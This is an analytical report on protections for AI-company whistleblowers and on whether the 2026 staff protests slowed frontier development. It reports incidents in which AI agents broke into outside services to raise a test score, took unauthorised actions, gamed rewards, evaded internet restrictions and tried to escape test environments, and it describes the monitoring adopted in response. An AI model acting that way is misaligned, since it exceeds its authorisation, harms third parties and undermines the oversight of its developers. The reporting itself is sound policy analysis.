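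Gandhi's worry about misuse is harder to answer, because letting every employee report dangers that break no law would bring officials more weak complaints, though the existing requirement of reasonable cause would filter out some. This change would also let an engineer report a danger she discovered by accident, which SB 53 may not allow.

The exclusion of outside evaluators may also matter more in future. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California created a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators that month. But SB 53 doesn't protect an evaluation company that loses its contract with a developer for reporting a danger.

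### The European directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people than SB 53. It protects current and former employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers' staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of an EU law covered by the directive. They can go straight to the authorities, and a contract cannot take away their rights. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm, the employer must prove it acted for other reasons.

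Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Like most American laws, it generally protects only reports of a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Poor risk management that would be legal in most American states could therefore be illegal in the EU. The person reporting it would not have to predict that it would cause 50 casualties. It is less clear how far these duties extend to a model that a company uses only internally.

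The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to make reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The office can demand documents from developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

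The directive also protects some public warnings. An employee can go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The same applies if she would risk retaliation by reporting to the authorities, or they would be unlikely to deal with the breach. Under these conditions she can reveal trade secrets if necessary to expose the breach.

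Most frontier AI staff don't work in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a message through the AI Office's tool, but American law would still govern her dismissal. The directive is useful to someone in a Dublin or Paris office. It doesn't cover Google DeepMind's London staff, though British law protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing a danger to anyone's health or safety in the public interest, even if nobody has broken the law.

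### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not copy California's category of covered employees. The San Francisco Public Press reports that AI staff will rely on New York's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. An employee must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as imminent danger.

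Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, but staff there don't need it to be protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law already covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. A law's wording matters more than whether it mentions AI. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a lawful danger is better protected under general laws like this one than under California's frontier AI law.

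### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect staff who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that might let a foreign government or criminals steal a model. Staff would not have to belong to a safety team or show that more than 50 people might be hurt.

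Under the proposal, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to federal court. She could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. Her employer could not use a confidentiality agreement to make her give up these rights. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call it the strongest of the federal proposals and add that it would stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

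Accounts differ on whether the original bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues describe covering contractors as an improvement in a later version. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the proposal had a better chance of becoming law as an amendment than alone.

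In late September 2026 Grassley also tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. He did not succeed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Its bipartisan support should help, but it had the same support in 2025 and has not yet become law.

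Supporters of the bill would like a stronger law. Bullock and Arnold consider its limits on who can receive a disclosure sensible, but note that it probably won't protect warnings about highly speculative harms, or disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal law create a secure reporting channel, run by an agency with the expertise to understand the disclosures. Sayidali and colleagues argue that current proposals don't address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

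A different federal law could weaken the protections that states already provide. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have displaced for three years state rules on how companies build AI models. Its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that under this plan federal law would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

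The proposals changed after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act would displace only weaker state laws. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would displace stronger state laws.

These bills could affect whistleblowers even if they left employment law alone. An ordinary engineer in California has protection mainly because SB 53 created duties that her company might break. If a federal law removed those duties without creating similar ones, her right to report violations could remain but cover far less of what her company does.

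### Four people

Each entry in the table applies to a direct employee who has reasonable grounds for concern and works under the law in that column. The federal column refers to Grassley's bill as introduced. In the EU column, the evaluator and the engineer report to a European authority instead of a state attorney general.

| Person | California | European Union | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
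| A safety evaluator reports to the state attorney general | Yes, for a catastrophic risk or a violation of law | Yes, for a suspected breach of the AI Act | Probably; a federal official would be a safer choice |
| An engineer outside the safety team does the same | Yes for a suspected violation; probably not for a lawful danger | Yes, on the same terms as the evaluator | Probably, on the same terms as the evaluator |
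| A researcher shares technical details with an outside safety group | No, unless the company authorised it | Usually not; the group is not an authority | No |
| A researcher resigns and warns in public | No specific protection for the warning | Yes, if the warning concerns a breach and meets the conditions for going public | No specific protection for the warning |

The engineer's situation shows the main weakness of SB 53. She may have seen the same test result as the evaluator, but her protection depends on her job description and on whether she can identify a broken rule. Before reporting, she would be wise to ask a lawyer whether the company's published framework covers the problem.

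A researcher who contacts an outside group has the least protection, although the group may understand the danger better than any official. She could report to the attorney general instead, but SB 53 does not provide for the attorney general to pass her report to a private group, and mentions only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients. A company can therefore decide which outside experts may examine its technical secrets, unless a law requires it to give them access.

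A public warning can be lawful even if no law specifically protects it. If the researcher hasn't signed a non-disparagement agreement and reveals nothing confidential, her former employer usually has no grounds to sue her for saying that its work is dangerous. But she has already given up her job, and she has to persuade the public without her best evidence.

### Equity, blacklists and unanswered reports

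A whistleblower who wins her case can still lose a lot of money. Back pay normally replaces lost wages, minus what she earned elsewhere. If a researcher loses $2 million of unvested equity but soon finds another job at the same salary, she has lost little in wages, so doubling her back pay adds very little. She could argue that compensation should include the shares, but the company would dispute what they were worth and whether she would have stayed long enough to earn them. If she resigned voluntarily, she would usually have no claim to them.

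A reward could make up the difference. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in larger cases. According to Bullock and Arnold, it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million. A bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who report illegal exports of AI chips a share of the resulting fines.

The same system would work poorly under California's AI law. The largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so even a 30 per cent share would be only $300,000. The AI Act's fines are large enough for a share to be a substantial reward. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, a tenth of which would be €60 million. But the EU directive offers no reward. A public fund could pay for useful reports even when there was no fine to share, though officials would have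 to judge how much a disputed warning was worth.

Informal blacklisting is even harder to prevent. The EU directive's definition of retaliation includes agreements between companies, even informal ones, to keep someone out of an industry. But a manager who thinks a candidate is troublesome can reject them without consulting any other company, and can say that another applicant was better. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its ethical AI team, after she protested at a colleague's dismissal. She later said she had been terrified of never working in technology again, according to the San Francisco Public Press. This fear is greater in a field with few employers, where hiring managers often know one another.

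The law can also protect a report without requiring anyone to act on it. California's attorney general may pass a covered employee's report to other officials but does not have to. The Institute for Law & AI found no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and no federal agency with established authority over such risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make them change what they are doing. European national authorities have to follow up on the reports they receive, but they too can impose a penalty only if there has been a breach.

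From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The summary will be anonymous and combine the reports, so the public may not learn from it which company caused concern. It should give some idea of whether staff are using the law, but someone would also have to publish what officials did next to show whether the reports changed anything.

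## Did the resignations and letters of 2026 slow AI development?

In the best-known protests by AI staff in 2026, people resigned and explained why in public, or signed a letter, rather than using the legal channels for reporting a danger. In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. It is unclear whether the protests caused these decisions, because OpenAI's agents also broke into other companies' computers that summer, which would have given any developer a reason to slow down.

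### The February resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes his two-page, footnoted letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". According to Scripps News, he also wrote that it had become hard to ensure an organisation's principles really guided its actions. The charge is serious but vague, and it gave Anthropic little to answer.

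Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation the same week in a New York Times essay about advertising. ChatGPT's users had told it about their medical fears and relationships, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". She argued that a company selling advertisements based on that archive would have an incentive to influence people in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made money, so fully addressing it would not have slowed the development of more powerful models.

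Tech Brew counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. None visibly slowed AI development. Later that month, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The break-in and the letter

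OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, and Fortune (2026) later reported five victims in total, Hugging Face and four other services.

One week after the disclosure, on 28 July, staff at several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the staff asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of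 automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet; the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the launch-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a calculation that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening, or about 4 per cent of the three companies' combined staff. These percentages are approximate because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

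That is close to the share of Google's workforce that signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, but the Maven signers were opposing their management. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The Decoder reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. If the companies slowed down afterwards, the letter is weak evidence that their staff made them do it, because some of the leaders whom staff would have had to persuade had signed it.

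The signers also wanted different things, but the request was modest enough for them all to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for it.

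Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential to improve commuting. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures, which is probably right given how much the signers' views differed.

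### The August pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It did not mention the letter or any other pressure from staff. The timing supports its account. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. By 29 July, the day after the letter appeared, Altman had said that the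 incident had forced the company to pause training.

The delay produced new safeguards. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from its other systems, and it extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Two employees had asked for better monitoring months before the break-in, without success. The new rules also gave staff a formal power to stop work. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

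On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, paused the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Both the company and Nolan (2026) link these pauses to incidents made public on 30 July and 4 August, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Anthropic mentioned that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter, but only when discussing coordination across the industry, which it treated as separate from its own pauses.

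Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work before the letter and the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Reviewers found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. The security team meanwhile led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took about 150 product engineers off their usual work and halted most new product features.

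In the company's own account, employees whose job was to watch for faults found some, and managers stopped work to fix them without anyone having to protest. A safety team with enough authority may slow a company down more through its routine work than its members could by resigning.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread of seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Both were racing towards AI that could improve itself and become far more capable than people, he said, and were "gambling with our lives".

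Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints most of the thread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private to being afraid. He tried to explain why they kept building it, writing that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first.

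Coxon thought this reasoning set too low a standard. He argued that a company should be extraordinarily confident it has no better option before it tries to solve the safety problem at top speed while building the dangerous system. He also thought that no private company should make that decision. As an alternative, American companies could agree to limit their pace, which he thought "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made more realistic. Preventing a global race would be harder and might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should carry on without protest because the work was "happening anyway" (the replaceability argument) or use the moment to demand different conditions.

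Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to say this. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, when staff had to stay six before any equity vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which counters the suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are a form of advertising. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could afford the loss better than some colleagues. He had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, which makes it less likely that he was attacking Anthropic to benefit his OpenAI shares.

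Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. This is compatible with his thread, where he accused the company of joining a reckless race, because a company can do that without breaking its own rules. He was worried about what Anthropic would do later, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". But his statement to Mills limits what outsiders could learn from him. He revealed what people inside thought and did not accuse Anthropic of any specific breach, so he is better described as someone who left and gave his reasons than as a whistleblower, the term some headlines used.

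His post had 115 million views by the following evening, according to Mills. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received in 2024. A view only means that the post appeared on somebody's screen, so view counts are weak evidence of how many people he persuaded.

The reply from his colleague Evan Hubinger may have mattered as much as the post, because an ex-employee's claim about what his colleagues believe is harder to dismiss when one of them confirms it under his own name and still has a job to lose. Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Besides giving the estimate of extinction risk mentioned earlier, he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Much of the coverage left out his qualification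 that he thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence emerging once AI systems began to improve themselves.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei did not dispute the diagnosis either. paddo quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, four days after the resignation, he published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* calls it a three-step proposal to slow things down. According to the news agency ANI, the steps were to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

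The essay is the strongest evidence that a resignation changed what a company did. It came within days and dealt with the problem Coxon had described, and Amodei had publicly agreed with him. paddo was less impressed and described the essay as a plan to keep building.

Anthropic had been moving in this direction for months before Coxon resigned on 8 September. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Amodei signed the July letter. On 31 August the company wrote that it planned an independent review of its incidents by METR and would say more "in the coming weeks" about helping to coordinate the industry's pace, so some sort of statement was already on its way. Anthropic was not alone either, as Pachocki published his own essay on 6 September. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish his essay sooner, make it blunter or add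 the promise about evaluators, but only a draft from before the resignation would show which of these he did, if any.

### The shelved model and David Robinson

OpenAI had a second scare that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had paused all training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

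Shelving a planned product probably costs a company more than a two-week pause, and this was the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a model for safety reasons. The test results are enough to explain the decision. Still, someone had to judge that they were bad enough, and the public argument of the previous three weeks would have made a release harder to defend. No executive has said that the argument affected the decision.

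A few days later another senior employee, David Robinson, left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* dates his essay in The Atlantic to 3 October. The essay came after all the pauses and the shelved release, so it cannot have caused them.

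Robinson's argument was different from Coxon's. According to thezvi, he is not especially worried about extinction. He thinks OpenAI's culture is unsafe even by ordinary industrial standards. The company relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures". Such failures were tolerable when models could do little damage, but he thinks today's agents are too powerful for a company to rely on learning from its accidents.

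He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not become a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He also doubted that careful management would be enough. Current tests cannot show that a model will behave well when nobody is watching, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested, so he thinks companies need new science before they build much more capable systems.

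OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. An employee known as roon called iterative deployment, the method Robinson criticises, a "massive success" and argued that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through that method. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, accepted the core of Robinson's criticism and said that practices that had worked for 2025's models were no longer sufficient. thezvi thought Robinson did not go far enough, arguing that an airport's safety methods would not control a system more intelligent than its operators.

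Robinson's criticism should be easier for outsiders to follow up than the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, which they cannot check. Outsiders can find out whether OpenAI hires safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power, and whether it gives those engineers the authority to delay a launch.

### Was it the staff or the incidents?

thezvi credits Coxon with "the tipping point for the current preference cascade", meaning that his resignation led people who had kept their worries private to voice them. There is some support for this. Colleagues backed him openly, his chief executive largely agreed with him, and Robinson described himself as joining a "parade of former colleagues". New York Magazine ran a cover feature of interviews with people who had left.

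But others had begun to speak out before Coxon, and they usually pointed to the incidents. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the recent hacking and scheming by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Altman described the Hugging Face attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Coxon himself said the attack had made agreements between companies more likely.

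The table sets the companies' main decisions beside the possible causes.

| Company decision | Staff action before it | Incident or test result | Public credit to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, July to August | Private warnings; the first restrictions came before the letter | Attack on Hugging Face | None |
| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | The letter | Evidence of dangerous hacking ability | None known |
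| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | The letter | Claude's actions on real systems | None for the pause itself |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, 12 September | The letter; Coxon | The summer's incidents, less directly | Amodei largely agreed with Coxon |
| OpenAI pauses training again, by 25 September | The letter; Coxon | Agent evades internet restrictions | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The letter; Coxon | Poor results in internal tests | None known |

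Every pause closely followed an incident or a test result that would explain it without any protest. The staff's influence is easier to see in what executives said and promised. Even there, Anthropic later cited the difficulty of finding and fixing the faults behind its own incidents as one reason for supporting a coordinated approach to pacing.

The last column deserves some suspicion, because a company has little to gain by admitting that it gave way to its employees. Citing an incident lets managers present a pause as their own prudent decision. But the dates, which do not depend on anyone's honesty about motives, also point to the incidents as the cause.

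Well-known employees also resigned in February, when there was no recent disaster to point to, and nothing slowed down. This is only a rough comparison, because Hitzig wrote about advertising and Sharma wrote in general terms, while Coxon made a direct accusation that anyone could understand. Still, OpenAI would probably have paused in July without the letter, and the letter alone probably would not have made it pause.

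The incidents and the protests may also have reinforced each other. The company can call a break-in a fixable mistake in one test environment, but that explanation is harder to accept when employees say publicly that the underlying problem is unsolved. Internal records could show whether OpenAI's managers thought about their staff when they extended a pause or shelved a model.

### What had changed by December

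The pauses were short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August after pausing it for several weeks. The new monitoring may have a longer-lasting effect, because it makes all later training of the strongest models more expensive.

The promise of outside evaluators has been only partly kept, because OpenAI's November agreements give its four assessors much less access than Altman offered in September.

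Officials also started asking more questions. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October, and the broadcaster KSAT reported that company witnesses and recent former staff took part. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI systems, has collected video testimony from staff. Both put insiders' views on the public record, but other people will have to act on them.

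The companies went on releasing models. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, and began releasing it two days later with extra safeguards and limited access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two weeks after Coxon left. Asianet Newsable reports that Opus 5.5 had tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. Google and Meta announced new models around the end of the month, and thezvi worried that stronger competition from them would make a slowdown harder to arrange. Investors were not deterred either, and Anthropic held a record share sale in November.

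Nothing binding changed in federal policy. In early December, Congress still had several frontier AI bills before it but had passed none. The closest step to what the signers had requested came in late September, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, Reuters reported. A warning channel is useful, but it doesn't let either country check that the other has slowed down. There is also no evidence that the letter led to the talks.

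### A letter addressed to the government

*Pacing the Frontier* may have won the companies' support because it didn't require them to do anything. A reader of thezvi's post argued that open letters by employees work when they put pressure on management, as the one at OpenAI did in 2023. This letter was aimed at US policy instead. The reader compared its signers to the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons and had little say in how governments used them, even though they had helped build them.

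Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters were extremely useful because officials know they can't judge which technical warnings are important, and a credible public statement by insiders helps them justify acting. viemccoy also defended the signers' decision to address the government, since they were asking it to do something the companies could not do alone.

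An international system for pacing AI needs governments, because no company can verify what its foreign rivals are doing. But a company can slow its own work without such a system, and OpenAI and Anthropic each did so within weeks of the letter. The signers' claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone is therefore too strong, at least for short pauses after an embarrassing incident. The claim is also convenient for executives, who can agree that AI is moving too fast and leave the US government to act.

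AI companies give something up by supporting limits on development only when a government proposes a specific power to stop them. Anthropic's lobbying is a test of its support. According to Wiblin, it privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the commerce secretary could ask for a halt to training. The secretary would have to convince a single federal court in Washington that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe and that no milder measure would work. The judge would not defer to the government's view, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

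Wiblin understands why Anthropic would not want to give the Trump administration wide discretion over AI companies, given how it treated Anthropic earlier in the year. He suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that one unwilling or hostile official could not decide alone. After strong criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, though he blamed communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law but, according to Wiblin, had not offered to let states halt training themselves.

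So an employer can sincerely want a slowdown that binds everyone and still resist giving any particular official the power to impose one. Wiblin has urged Anthropic's staff to object to the bill. That request would be harder for them to sign than *Pacing the Frontier*, because their own managers are the people who could grant it.

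## Will staff keep their leverage as AI systems do more of the work?

*Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies might soon automate AI research. If that happens, its signers may lose influence. A company listens to its researchers partly because it needs them to write code and run experiments, and AI systems now do a large share of both.

### The loss-of-leverage argument

The argument has five steps:

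1. A large project needs the work of many people.
2. Any of them can decline, and if enough of them do, the leaders have to change the project or stop it.
3. The people doing the work can see what it is for, so the leaders also have to worry that one of them will tell outsiders.
4. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, the leaders need fewer people.
5. The leaders can then go ahead without those who object, and fewer people know what they are doing.

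Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They reasoned that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. Because each of these groups can refuse, no one person ever holds all the power. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but the special forces they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Davidson and his colleagues feared that a leader could one day replace such people with AI systems loyal only to him.

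They also warned that an AI company's leaders might build secret loyalties into models that other people would later rely on, or keep the most powerful models for themselves. Either would be hard to hide with hundreds of engineers working on the models, and much easier with ten.

Most disputes at AI companies are far less dramatic than a coup, but staff could lose leverage in them too as AI systems do more of the work. If a researcher refuses to work on a training run she thinks is dangerous, her manager has to find a willing colleague, unless a model can do her part. A threat of mass resignation, like the one that brought Sam Altman back in 2023, would also worry a board less if the company could carry on with a tenth of its staff.

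The scientists who refused weapons work had little leverage, because governments found other people to do it. A researcher who refuses alone may likewise have little leverage to lose to automation. The bigger losses would be the power of several hundred people to stop work together and the chance that one of them tells outsiders what the company is doing.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure counts lines of code that went into production, whereas executives' earlier figure of 90 per cent or more included scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was between 70 and 90 per cent, while one Anthropic engineer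 put his own at 100 per cent. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had disputed an earlier claim of 90 per cent.

Anthropic said in its October share filing that Claude made more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution", and that Anthropic warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating figures.

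The figures for output are just as hard to compare. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing gives an average of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the company counted differently. Anthropic said the first figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

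Code is a poor measure of whether a company needs its staff, because an engineer who writes none may still decide what to build and judge whether it works. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a better measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

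In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

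These are the companies' own figures, and both have reasons to exaggerate, since Anthropic sells a coding tool and both want investors. METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants, but METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

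Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In an explanation reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason, but the redactions leave Anthropic's own staff as almost the only people who know what is causing the acceleration.

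Automation has not yet reduced the number of staff. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from 940 at the end of 2024. But Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than it spends on staff, excluding pay in shares. Each employee therefore probably does a smaller share of the company's work than before.

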